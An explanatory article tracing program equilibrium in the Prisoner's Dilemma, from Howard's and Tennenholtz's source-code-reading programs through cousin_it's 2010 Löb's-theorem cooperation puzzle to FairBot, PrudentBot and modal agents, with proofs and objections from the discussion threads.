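# Cousin_it's "AI cooperation in practice" and cooperation between programs that read each other's source code

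## Programs that read each other's code before 2010

*AI cooperation in practice* is a short post that a user called cousin_it published in 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. It describes two programs with access to each other's source code. Each searches, up to some very large length, for a proof that the two of them will give the same output. A program that finds one outputs 1, and a program that doesn't outputs 0. If 1 stands for cooperating, this is a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cousin_it had a tentative proof that the two programs cooperate even if they are written quite differently. The post is known for extending cooperation to programs that differ. Programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves go back to the 1980s, but nobody on LessWrong had known how to get the same result between different programs.

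### The game

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs here are the ones that Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row is one unit better off defecting either way, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Column is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 2 each. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Only the order of the payoffs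 matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls them temptation (3), reward (2), punishment (1) and sucker's payoff (0).

In 1966 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating anyway. If the other player is as rational as you are and faces the same problem, they will reach the same conclusion you do, so the choice is between 2 each and 1 each. Decision theorists still disagree about whether this argument is sound, since your choice doesn't cause the other player's. Howard chose to stay out of that dispute and replaced the players with computer programs.

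### Program equilibrium and CliqueBot

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs C or D, and the players collect the payoffs in the table. The code each program receives is guaranteed to be the code that will run, a guarantee people rarely have in real life. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

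The dominance argument compares Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed. That assumption fails in a program game, because Column's program reads Row's and can respond to a change in it. Two DefectBots, programs that defect whatever they read, still form a program equilibrium with a payoff of 1 each, but there is now a better equilibrium as well.

It uses CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own. The name comes from Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. To make the comparison, CliqueBot needs its own text, and its author can't simply paste the text in, because the pasted copy would have to contain a copy of itself, and so on. Quining is the way round this. In the pseudocode below, OPPONENT is the opponent's source code, and FILL(x, y) means "put y, in quotation marks, where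 the underscore is in x":

```
T = "T = _ ; MINE = FILL(T, T) ; IF OPPONENT = MINE THEN C ELSE D" ;
MINE = FILL(T, T) ;
IF OPPONENT = MINE THEN C ELSE D
```

If the three lines are read as one continuous text, T contains the whole program, with an underscore in place of T's own value. Replacing that underscore with T makes MINE the complete text of the program.

Two CliqueBots have matching texts, so they cooperate and earn 2 each. If Column submits any other program, the texts differ and Row's CliqueBot defects. Column then gets 0 for cooperating or 1 for defecting, as the bottom row of the table shows. Both are worse than 2, and by symmetry Row can't gain by switching either, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects, because it cooperates only with copies of itself.

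### From McAfee to Fortnow

In an unpublished 1984 article, the economist R. P. McAfee described a program of this kind as a formula in the mathematical theory of computation. Howard found such a program independently and learned of McAfee's article only as his own paper was about to go to print. Howard started from the game theorist Ken Binmore's suggestion to study players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their complete programs) written on their foreheads. Binmore thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational.

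Howard wrote a self-recognising program in BASIC, called its strategy MIRROR, and imagined a tournament between five MIRRORs and five DefectBots in which each program plays every other program once. A DefectBot earns 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR earns 1 in each of its five games against DefectBots and 2 in each of its four games against other MIRRORs, for a total of 13. The DefectBots therefore finish behind the MIRRORs, even though they follow the dominance argument for defecting.

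Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave it its name, a precise definition and a much more general theorem. His programs receive both source codes as input, so they don't need quining, and they contain no loops, so they always halt. The theorem says that in any finite game, a program equilibrium can produce any combination of independent strategies, randomised or not, that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. As with CliqueBot, everyone submits the same text, but the threat is more elaborate. If one player's text differs, everybody else's program plays the strategy that holds that player to this lowest payoff.

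In the table above that minimum is 1, since a player can guarantee 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies, but so does an arrangement in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time, which gives Row an average of 1 and Column an average of 2.5. When programs can read each other's source code, mutual cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria, some of them rather unfair.

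Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) dropped the ban on loops. Players may submit any program, but their payoffs shrink with running time. A player whose program takes t steps receives the payoff multiplied by δ<sup>t</sup>, with δ slightly below 1, and a player whose program never halts receives nothing. Fortnow also proved a stronger theorem, in which the two programs can coordinate on a shared random draw. Each carries a random string, and the two strings together determine the pair of moves, so neither side can bias the result. When Fortnow's programs meet an unfamiliar opponent, they run it to see what it does and pick the reply that hurts it most, instead of defecting blindly. Cooperation still depends on comparing the programs' texts.

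### One added comment

Suppose a second programmer adds a comment, such as "version 2", to the end of CliqueBot. The comment has no effect on what the program does. She also adds it inside T, so that her program still recognises its own copies. When her program meets the original, the texts don't match, so both defect and get 1 each instead of the 2 each they could have had. If she forgets to change T, MINE still comes out as the old text, so her program cooperates with the original, the original defects, and she gets 0.

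Howard knew about this, and pointed out that a few extra spaces are enough to produce populations that cooperate within a type but not across types. He added drily that such behaviour is not unknown among people. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

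Several changes would let a program cooperate with programs that aren't identical to it. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest could differ. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, defined a "kinship-recognizing program" that accepts similar programs as well as identical ones. One could also give the program a list of acceptable opponents. All of these require someone to decide beforehand which programs to accept, so they don't help two programmers who have never heard of each other and have made different choices about everything.

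A more natural repair is to base the decision on the opponent's behaviour rather than its text. The program runs its opponent's code, with its own source code as the input, and copies the resulting move. It cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot. But if two such programs, A and B, play each other, A runs B, the simulated B runs A, that simulated A runs B again, and so on. The simulations never end, so neither program ever produces a move.

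The obvious thing to try next is a time limit: if the opponent hasn't finished after N steps, defect. Howard considered programs like this. The regress does end, but it ends badly. If both programs have the same limit, neither can finish within the other's limit, because simulating N steps takes at least N steps, and both defect. If one limit is far larger, the program with the smaller limit gives up and defects, and the other has time to watch it do so and defects too. Making the default C instead would get two such programs to cooperate, but any opponent could exploit them by wasting N steps before defecting. (Simulation can be made to work with the help of random numbers. Plain copying can't.)

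### What LessWrong had

Meanwhile, people on LessWrong approached the same problem through decision theory. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replaced the two prisoners with humanity and an AI that cares only about paperclips, to remove any sympathy between the players. Most early commenters assumed that humanity should defect, but Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said he would. One reader saw no way out of the infinite recursion of each side thinking about the other and proposed choosing at random. Another thought that two perfectly rational agents that can verify each other's rationality would cooperate because their choices are "the outputs of equivalent computations".

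Yudkowsky's own rule, as cousin_it reported it, was to cooperate if and only if he expected the other player to cooperate if and only if he did. It sounds right, but it isn't yet a program. Read as a bare equation, "I cooperate exactly when our moves match", it has no solution against DefectBot: if you cooperate the moves don't match, so you should defect, and then they do match, so you should cooperate. Everything depends on what "expect" means. The only way anyone on the site knew to carry out the rule, cousin_it wrote, was "reasoning from symmetry", in other words quining. That doesn't help a human-made AI that meets one built by aliens. (cousin_it had looked for academic work on the subject with the wrong keywords and, according to *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* (2012), came across it later by accident.)

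### Proofs about programs

The 2010 post replaces "expect" with "find a proof", and to see what that does one needs a little logic.

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The most important one here is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(x) means "the number after x". These are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, where 1 is defined as S(0) and 2 as S(S(0)). The second axiom turns S(0) + S(0) into S(S(0) + 0), and the first turns that into S(S(0)).

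A program can check such a proof mechanically by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and this check always finishes. So a program can also find every valid proof up to some length by generating every possible text up to that length and checking each one. This search is also guaranteed to finish, though it would take an extremely long time.

Gödel numbering turns source code into numbers, so "this program outputs C when it reads that one" becomes a statement of arithmetic that PA may be able to prove. A proof doesn't have to retrace the program's run. For example, a program that counts to 10<sup>100</sup> and then outputs C would run too long for anyone to see it finish, but the proof that it outputs C is short. Proofs might therefore succeed where simulation loops forever.

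□P is the statement, inside the theory, that the theory proves P. People easily confuse □P with P, and cousin_it spent much of the comment thread correcting them. DefectBot gives a simple example of the difference. PA proves that DefectBot defects. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so the statement "PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates" is true, but PA can't prove that statement. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so ruling out such a proof amounts to showing that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Adding "PA is consistent" to PA as a new axiom gives a stronger theory, which Barasz and colleagues call PA+1, and this theory does prove the statement about DefectBot.

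The diagonal lemma lets statements refer to themselves, much as quining lets programs refer to their own source code. For any property of statements that PA can express, the lemma guarantees a statement G for which PA proves "G if and only if G has that property" (strictly, if and only if G's Gödel number has it). If the property is "contains fewer than a thousand symbols", G is true or false depending on its own length. If the property is "PA proves it", the lemma gives a statement H for which PA proves H ↔ □H.

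Is H true? At first sight it could go either way. Perhaps H is true and PA proves it, or perhaps H is false and PA doesn't, and both seem perfectly coherent. The logician Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 settles the matter:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

PA proves □H → H, since that is half of the equivalence that defines H. So PA proves H, and H is true.

Löb's theorem is that PA can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for those P that it also proves. This looks wrong to most people when they first see it, because the implication sounds like something one could safely assert about any P. PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, so it also proves the implication for that statement. For 0 = 1, the implication □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this claim it would also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second theorem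 again. The easier of cousin_it's two puzzles, about a program that outputs 1 if it finds a proof that it outputs 1, is H rewritten as code, with a limit on the length of the proofs the program checks.

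## The 2010 post, its two puzzles and its proof

A program A knows its own source code. It generates every possible proof up to length 3^^^^3 and checks each one. As soon as it finds a valid proof that A returns 1, it outputs 1. If it finds none, it outputs 0. What does A return?

That is the easier puzzle in *AI cooperation in practice*. (The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion 3s high. 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger than that.)

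In the harder puzzle, A and B each have access to both programs' source code. Each returns 1 if it finds a proof that their outputs are equal, and 0 otherwise. A's limit is again 3^^^^3, but B may use a different proof system and a different limit. The puzzle is to work out what they return.

cousin_it put these questions to LessWrong in the summer of 2010, no later than 10 August, and thought that the answers were 1 for the first puzzle and mutual cooperation for the second. The post came with plenty of warnings. cousin_it had been studying the subject for four days, called the proof "probably wrong or incomplete", and joked that the margin was too small to contain it. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, asked for the proofs to go on the site's wiki, and cousin_it put them there.

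### Why the first program returns 1

Cousin_it says the proof follows the same steps in the same order as Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, but also tracks proof lengths. The version here is reconstructed from the comment thread and the standard proof of Löb's theorem. It uses PA as the proof system and at first leaves out the length limits.

Let P be the statement "A returns 1". The diagonal lemma supplies a statement φ for which PA proves

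φ ↔ (□φ → P).

So φ amounts to "if PA proves this very statement, then A returns 1". The rest goes as follows.

1. PA proves □φ → □P. Suppose there is a proof of φ. Then PA proves □φ → P, because φ is equivalent to it. PA also proves □φ, because it can check the proof of φ line by line. Together these give a proof of P. All of this is reasoning about finite texts, and PA can carry it out.
2. PA proves □P → P. This comes from A's source code: if there is a proof that A returns 1, A finds it and returns 1.
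3. PA proves □φ → P, by joining steps 1 and 2.
4. PA proves φ, because φ is equivalent to what step 3 established.
5. PA proves □φ, because there is now a proof of φ for it to check.
6. PA proves P, from steps 3 and 5.

So a proof that A returns 1 exists, A finds it, and A returns 1.

Only step 2 is specific to A. The other steps work for any statement P, which is why Löb's theorem is so general and why the whole puzzle depends on A's code being explicitly written to return 1 if it finds a proof that A returns 1.

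### Do the length limits fit together?

The real program only checks proofs up to its length limit, so □ must mean "has a proof no longer than a given bound", and the bound differs from step to step. cousin_it called these bounds n<sub>1</sub>, n<sub>2</sub> and so on up to n<sub>max</sub>, the limit in A's own code. φ becomes "if φ has a proof no longer than n<sub>1</sub>, then A returns 1". In the original post, this was a piece of code called "box", which obtained its own text by quining.

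The proof of φ in step 4 must be no longer than n<sub>1</sub>. Step 1 turns a proof of φ into a longer proof of P, which must still be short enough for A to find.

Wei Dai, a LessWrong regular, asked whether this can always be arranged. The argument would fail if n<sub>1</sub> had to be larger than n<sub>max</sub> however large n<sub>max</sub> was. Since φ mentions n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>max</sub>, raising the limits could make the proof of φ longer, which would force n<sub>1</sub> up again, and so on.

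cousin_it had only "a very rough" answer, which was that the proof grows with the complexity of describing these numbers and not with the numbers themselves. "3^^^^3" takes six characters to write. A proof that mentions it can therefore be a few thousand characters long, and n<sub>1</sub> can be far larger than that while still being tiny next to n<sub>max</sub>. Wei Dai also pointed out that running "box" would take many more than n<sub>1</sub> steps. That does no harm, since the proof of φ reasons about the code without running it. The answer is plausible, but it isn't a proof, and it took later work to supply explicit bounds.

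### Two programs with different proof systems

For the second puzzle, let Q be "A and B return the same value". Copying the first proof directly doesn't work. If A's system proves Q, then A returns 1, but B may search a different system and find no proof there. So "if A's system proves Q, then Q" doesn't follow from the code.

cousin_it's trick was to replace "I prove" with "we both prove" everywhere. Write EX for "A's system proves X and B's system proves X". If EQ holds, A finds a proof of Q and returns 1, B finds a proof of Q and returns 1, and their outputs are the same. So both systems can prove EQ → Q simply by inspecting the two programs.

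Now take a φ for which both systems prove φ ↔ (Eφ → Q), and go through the six steps again:

- If both systems prove φ, both prove Eφ → Q. Each can also check the two proofs of φ, its own and the other's, so both prove Eφ. Hence both prove Q. Each system can follow this reasoning, so each proves Eφ → EQ.
- Combined with EQ → Q, this gives Eφ → Q, which is equivalent to φ. So both systems prove φ.
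- Both can check that they have done so, which gives Eφ, and therefore Q.

A finds its proof of Q and returns 1, and so does B.

Neither A's system nor B's has to assume that what the other proves is true. Each only has to be able to verify the other's proofs, which is a mechanical check. Both systems do need the properties that the proof of Löb's theorem uses, but according to cousin_it, nearly all the systems people work with have them.

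The argument also assumes little about B's code. B must return 1 if it finds a proof of Q within its limit, and A's system must be able to prove that B has this property. B could contain an extra comment, be written in another programming language, or try some shortcuts before starting the full search. In reply to a question about shortcuts, cousin_it pointed out that the other program doesn't need to prove that the shortcuts are any good, only that they end either in a 1 or in the full search.

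### CooperateBot and DefectBot

If B is CooperateBot, it always returns 1, so "A and B return the same value" means "A returns 1". This is the first puzzle again, so A cooperates. A gets 2, but it could have gotten 3 by defecting.

Against DefectBot, which returns 0, A also returns 0 if the proof system is consistent. If A returned 1, it would have found a proof that its output equals DefectBot's. That statement would be false, and since the system can also verify by calculation that A returned 1, it would be inconsistent.

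But both outputs are now 0, so they are equal. This is what A was trying to prove, and the last paragraph proved it in a few lines. One commenter asked why A doesn't find the same short proof and cooperate, which would be a contradiction. cousin_it replied that A can't use that proof because it assumes that A's proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem the system can't prove its own consistency. A different proof goes through A's entire search step by step and shows that it fails, but that proof is too long for A to find.

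This also fixes Yudkowsky's rule, "I cooperate exactly when our moves match", which as a bare equation had no solution against DefectBot. If A instead cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the moves match, it can defect and match DefectBot's move without contradiction.

The same reasoning works against any opponent that defects, including CliqueBot, so A is unexploitable. Two programs of this kind are therefore in a program equilibrium. If B's programmer submits a different program and A still cooperates, A has proved that the outputs match, so the new program also cooperates and earns 2, as before. If A defects, the new program gets at most 1.

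### Objections in the comments

Much of the thread consists of people discovering that provable and true are different things. (Another user complained that mistaken criticisms were collecting more votes than the replies that corrected them, and cousin_it, who had kept quiet about it, was grateful.)

Several readers thought that A would fall into an infinite regress, because to find out what it returns it must first find out what it returns, until it reached the length limit and returned 0. A program that simulates itself would do this, but A only checks proofs. The regress rules out one way of proving that A returns 1, and A finds another. cousin_it added that A would return 1 even without a length limit.

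Another objection was that 0 is as good an answer as 1, just as "this statement is true" can be called either true or false. The reply was that A corresponds to H, a statement about provability that logicians call the Henkin sentence. The six steps produce a proof, so a program could return 0 only if it failed to find that proof.

The answer doesn't depend on how somebody implements the proof checker, as long as the checker is correct, though one commenter, Tim Tyler, held that it does. The set of valid proofs up to a given length depends only on the formal system, and A searches all of them, in whatever order. The choice of formal system does matter a little, because in a perverse language where writing the number 1 takes 3^^^3 symbols, the proof might not fit within the length limit. An unstated assumption of the puzzle is that the system isn't like this.

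A subtler proposal for the second puzzle was to make "return 1" A's final line. Suppose A's search fails and A is about to return 0. B can't be about to return 1, because it would then have a proof that the outputs match, and they wouldn't. So B also returns 0, the outputs match, and A may as well return 1 instead. But a program with this final line always returns 1, which makes it CooperateBot with a very long delay. The reasoning also assumes that B's proof system is correct, which A can't prove.

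My favourite is the worry that the method proves too much.

Replacing "A returns 1" with "2 = 3" gives an invalid proof that 2 = 3. The diagonal lemma gives a φ equivalent to □φ → 2 = 3. This φ could be false only if it were provable and 2 didn't equal 3, but a false statement can't be provable, so φ is true. This seems to prove φ, which would make φ provable, and so 2 = 3. The mistake is in "a false statement can't be provable". PA can't prove that about itself, so the argument isn't a proof in PA. In the six steps, A's code guaranteed □P → P, which took the place of this claim, but no code guarantees that a proof of 2 = 3 would make 2 equal 3. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* has a similar exercise, with an apparent proof that 2 = 1.

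### Searching for disproofs as well

Suppose A also looked for proofs that it returns 0, and returned 0 if it found one of those first. Step 2 would then fail, because a proof that A returns 1 would no longer guarantee that it does. A might find a proof that it returns 0 first. To rule that out, the system would have to prove that it doesn't contain both proofs, and so that it is consistent, at least up to the length in question.

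The step fails. If it worked, the same argument would also show that the altered program returns 0, because the program treats 1 and 0 alike. cousin_it had started from a similar problem, about a program that outputs whichever number it first proves it will output, and didn't know the answer. It may depend on the order in which the program checks the proofs.

### The cost of the search

cousin_it guessed that the proof the programs need would have a length of about 10,000. That is nothing next to 3^^^^3, but finding it by brute force would mean trying some 2<sup>10,000</sup> texts, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Another commenter estimated what is feasible: a length limit of about 50 on a home computer, 100 for a worldwide distributed effort, and 500 for a computer the size of the universe that performs one operation per bit in each unit of Planck time (the shortest time that has a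 clear meaning in physics). These are rough guesses, but the gap is so wide that it hardly matters.

Shortcuts could help two cooperative programs find their proof sooner, but they don't help against DefectBot, because there is no proof to find and A has to search to the end before it can defect.

One reader suggested that the programs exchange proofs, since checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one. Each program would cooperate if it received a valid proof that the other cooperates on receiving a valid proof. cousin_it liked the idea but noticed that "valid proof" has to refer to itself, and that two programmers could set up this self-reference in incompatible ways. Their programs would then defect against each other, as two CliqueBots with different comments do. The reader agreed that the idea was at best a way to speed up the original method.

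### Ranking the outcomes

Nesov wanted a program that would also take advantage of CooperateBot. His version runs two searches:

```
IF there is a proof that A defects and B cooperates THEN D
ELSE IF there is a proof that both cooperate THEN C
ELSE D
```

The first search succeeds against CooperateBot, by the same argument as in the first puzzle, and A gets 3. In general, the program would list every pair of moves from best to worst for itself, look for a proof of each in turn, and play its part in the first pair for which it finds one.

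Commenters took a while to notice the flaw. When two such programs meet, the Löb argument needs "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate". But A runs the second search only if the first one fails, and to prove that it fails, the system must prove that it contains no proof of "A defects and B cooperates". An inconsistent system would contain one, so this is the disproof problem again. Nesov added a note to his comment saying the construction was "not obviously possible".

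The proposed repair was to give the first search a much lower limit than the second. The system can then go through every text that the first search covers and confirm that none of them is the unwanted proof. This takes an exponentially long proof, but the second limit can be set high enough to allow it. cousin_it thought this would work. Each further pair in the ranking, however, needs a limit exponentially larger than the one before. Another suggestion was to let the second search assume that the first had failed, which might avoid the huge limits, but nobody in the thread worked it out in full.

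Even a repaired program wouldn't settle the outcome when the players rank the outcomes differently. Suppose A and B each name a whole number of dollars, and each gets the amount it named if the total is at most 10, and nothing otherwise. Two programs could use Löb's theorem to hold each other to a 5-5 split or, equally well, to a 9-1 split. If A's list starts with 9 for A and B's list starts with 9 for B, the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

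cousin_it's view was that there are two separate problems here, enforcing a deal and choosing a fair one. Quining and Löb's theorem are both methods of enforcement, and with a good method of enforcement you can implement almost any idea of fairness. Deciding what is fair is much harder, especially when the players can't compensate each other with side payments, and cousin_it thought that people should study it without any particular enforcement method in mind.

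## From one program to a class of programs, 2012 to 2014

In 2012 cousin_it rewrote the argument for a paper with the working title "Self-referential decision algorithms" and posted parts of the draft on LessWrong for others to check. The new version, *Löbian cooperation, version 2*, answers a question that the 2010 post had left vague, which is how much two programs can differ and still cooperate. It starts from a theory T, a number N and a computable function F, and defines a set of programs. A program A belongs to the set if:

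- A never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and
- T can prove, in at most N symbols, that A cooperates with any program B for which T has a proof, of at most F(N) symbols, that A and B make the same move.

The program from the 2010 post belongs to the set if N is large enough. So do versions of it that are written in different code, search a little further, or use a stronger theory. Any two members cooperate with each other. They also form a program equilibrium, for the same reason that two copies of the 2010 program do.

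### Löb's theorem with a length limit

To show that two members cooperate, cousin_it needed a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It says that there is a computable function f with the following property, for any theory T that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list, any statement S and any number n:

Suppose T has a proof of n symbols that if S has a proof in T of at most f(n) symbols, then S is true. Then S is a theorem of T.

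The 2010 proof followed Löb's own steps. The new proof is shorter and derives the result from a bounded version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a method cousin_it credited to Kripke or Kreisel. In this version, if T proves in n symbols that it has no proof of 0 = 1 within f(n) symbols, then T is inconsistent.

The proof of the Gödel version uses a contrary program R, which checks all proofs of up to g(n) symbols, where g(n) is much larger than n. If R finds a proof that it won't print anything, it prints. If it finds a proof that it will print something, or finds neither proof, it stops without printing. So whenever R finds a proof, T also has a proof of the opposite, which simulates R step by step. The length of this second proof is exponential in g(n) but still less than f(n), so T would have a contradiction within f(n) symbols.

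Suppose T proves in n symbols that it has no such contradiction. With a few more symbols, T can prove that R finds nothing and therefore prints nothing. But this proof is shorter than g(n), so R finds it and prints, which means T is inconsistent.

The Löb version follows from the Gödel version. Löb's condition, put as a contrapositive, is that T proves in n symbols that if S is false, T has no proof of S within f(n) symbols. Adding "S is false" to T as an axiom gives a larger theory. A contradiction in the larger theory would amount to a proof of S in T, so the larger theory proves, in about n symbols, that it has no contradiction within about f(n) symbols. By the Gödel version, the larger theory is inconsistent, so T proves S.

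One commenter objected that the condition can never hold, because the digits of f(n) take up more than n symbols and so a proof of n symbols can't mention f(n). But the proof doesn't need the digits, just as the 2010 proof didn't need the digits of 3^^^^3. It can describe a program that computes f and refer to that program's output on input n, which takes a fixed number of symbols plus the few needed to write n. For small n, even this takes too many symbols, but then the theorem's condition fails and the theorem remains true.

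cousin_it called these proofs tentative. Another user wrote out the Gödel version with exact symbol counts and listed four assumptions that still needed proof. A reader then pointed to a paper by the logician Pavel Pudlák, which cousin_it thought contained almost exactly the required result. Since f was only "some computable function", the theorem didn't yet settle what limits actual programs would need.

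### What academics had and hadn't done

Around this time cousin_it came across the academic work on program equilibrium. Earlier searches by cousin_it and by Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematics postdoc who had looked as a favour, had missed it. cousin_it found Fortnow's paper while looking for something else, probably work on decisions with limited computation time. According to *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"*, the episode gave cousin_it "a mini-crisis of faith" and a new appreciation of academia.

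The papers by Tennenholtz and Fortnow covered cooperation between programs with matching texts, and a 2012 paper by Peters and Szentes extended this to functions that one can define but not necessarily compute. As far as cousin_it knew, none of these papers included Löbian cooperation. Cousin_it had just overlooked this literature and made the claim cautiously, but the later paper on the subject also treats the result as new.

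### FairBot

The later paper came out of a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held in Berkeley in April 2013. Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky wrote it and announced a preprint on LessWrong that June.

The central program is FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. In the announcement, Barasz and colleagues say that cousin_it introduced this algorithm in the 2010 post. The paper credits the proof that two FairBots cooperate to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it's real name) and reproduces the proof with his permission. LaVictoire and colleagues date the draft to 2012.

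The program in the post looked for a proof that the two outputs are equal, while the paper's program looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates. The paper doesn't compare the two, but one can show that they behave the same way if both use PA and have no limit on proof length.

Let A be "the program cooperates with its opponent" and B be "the opponent cooperates with the program". The post's program satisfies A ↔ □(A ↔ B), while FairBot satisfies A ↔ □B. We can therefore compare □(A ↔ B) with □B for the post's program.

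- Suppose PA proves A ↔ B. PA can check that proof, so it also proves □(A ↔ B). The program cooperates in that case, so PA proves A. From A and A ↔ B it gets B.
- Suppose PA proves B. If it also proved A, it would have a proof of A ↔ B, and the program would cooperate. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem it proves A, and with A and B both proved it has A ↔ B.

PA can carry out both arguments itself, including the use of Löb's theorem, so it proves that □(A ↔ B) and □B are equivalent. The program from the post therefore cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does, as FairBot does. (An opponent that compares texts could still treat them differently, and with length limits one search might succeed where the other just fails.)

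FairBot is unexploitable, and like the program in the post, it can cooperate with versions of itself that use a different theory. Barasz and colleagues point out that the theories may even contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. This works because both theories contain PA, which is enough for the Löb argument.

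### Modal agents

FairBot's definition is one line of provability logic, where □ means "it is provable that": "FairBot cooperates with X" ↔ □("X cooperates with FairBot"). Barasz and colleagues call any program with a definition of this kind a modal agent. Its formula may use "and", "or", "not" and □, and may mention what the opponent does against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Every mention of the opponent's move must be inside a □, so the agent can act on what is provable about the opponent, but not directly on what the opponent does.

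This restriction ensures that a game between any two modal agents has exactly one outcome. Without it, "I cooperate if you do" would have two solutions when it plays itself, and "I cooperate if you don't" can have none. CooperateBot and DefectBot are modal agents too, whose formulas are "true" and "false". CliqueBot isn't one, because it distinguishes between programs that behave identically but have different source code.

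The outcome can be worked out without finding any proofs, by using levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □P holds at a level if P holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □P holds there. That fixes both agents' moves at level 0, which fix their moves at level 1, and so on. After finitely many levels the moves stop changing, and these final moves are the ones the agents actually make. Logicians call such a structure a Kripke frame, and *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares the method to using truth tables in ordinary logic.

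Level 0 represents the case where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't. At level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, isn't, and so on. As far as anyone knows, all these theories are consistent, so the programs' actual moves are the ones at high levels. The lower levels still affect what each theory can prove. PA proves a statement about these moves if it holds at every level, PA+1 if it holds from level 1 upwards, and PA+2 if it holds from level 2 upwards.

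When two FairBots play each other, each □ holds automatically at level 0, so both cooperate. At level 1, each cooperates if the other cooperated at level 0, which it did. At every later level, each cooperates if the other cooperated at all earlier levels, so both keep cooperating. Mutual defection never starts, because an agent that cooperates when it finds a proof of the other's cooperation always cooperates at level 0.

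Löb's theorem follows from the definition of the levels by ordinary induction. If □P → P holds at every level, then P holds at level 0, therefore at level 1, and so on.

Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at level 0 but defects at level 1 and every higher level, because DefectBot defects at a lower level. FairBot's actual move is therefore to defect. PA+1 can prove this, but PA can't, because FairBot cooperates at level 0.

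### PrudentBot

FairBot has the same weakness as the 2010 program: it cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2.

Some readers may think it is a virtue to cooperate with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues reply with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold, and going out would infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to go out and infect people in return. Anything that doesn't respond to predictions about you can be a CooperateBot, including a rock that happens not to fall on your head. If you care about the other side's welfare, the payoffs change and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

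So they wanted an unexploitable agent that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. LaVictoire had earlier come up with an agent called Masquerade that did nearly all of this but failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found nothing better until Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a program that computes the outcomes of matches between modal agents. (People at the workshop called these matches "modal combat".)

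What they then found was PrudentBot. It cooperates with X if and only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The test with DefectBot identifies opponents that cooperate with anyone. Level 0 does not count for PA+1, so the test at any level is whether X defected against DefectBot at every lower level from 1 up. The table shows the first-named program's move.

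| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

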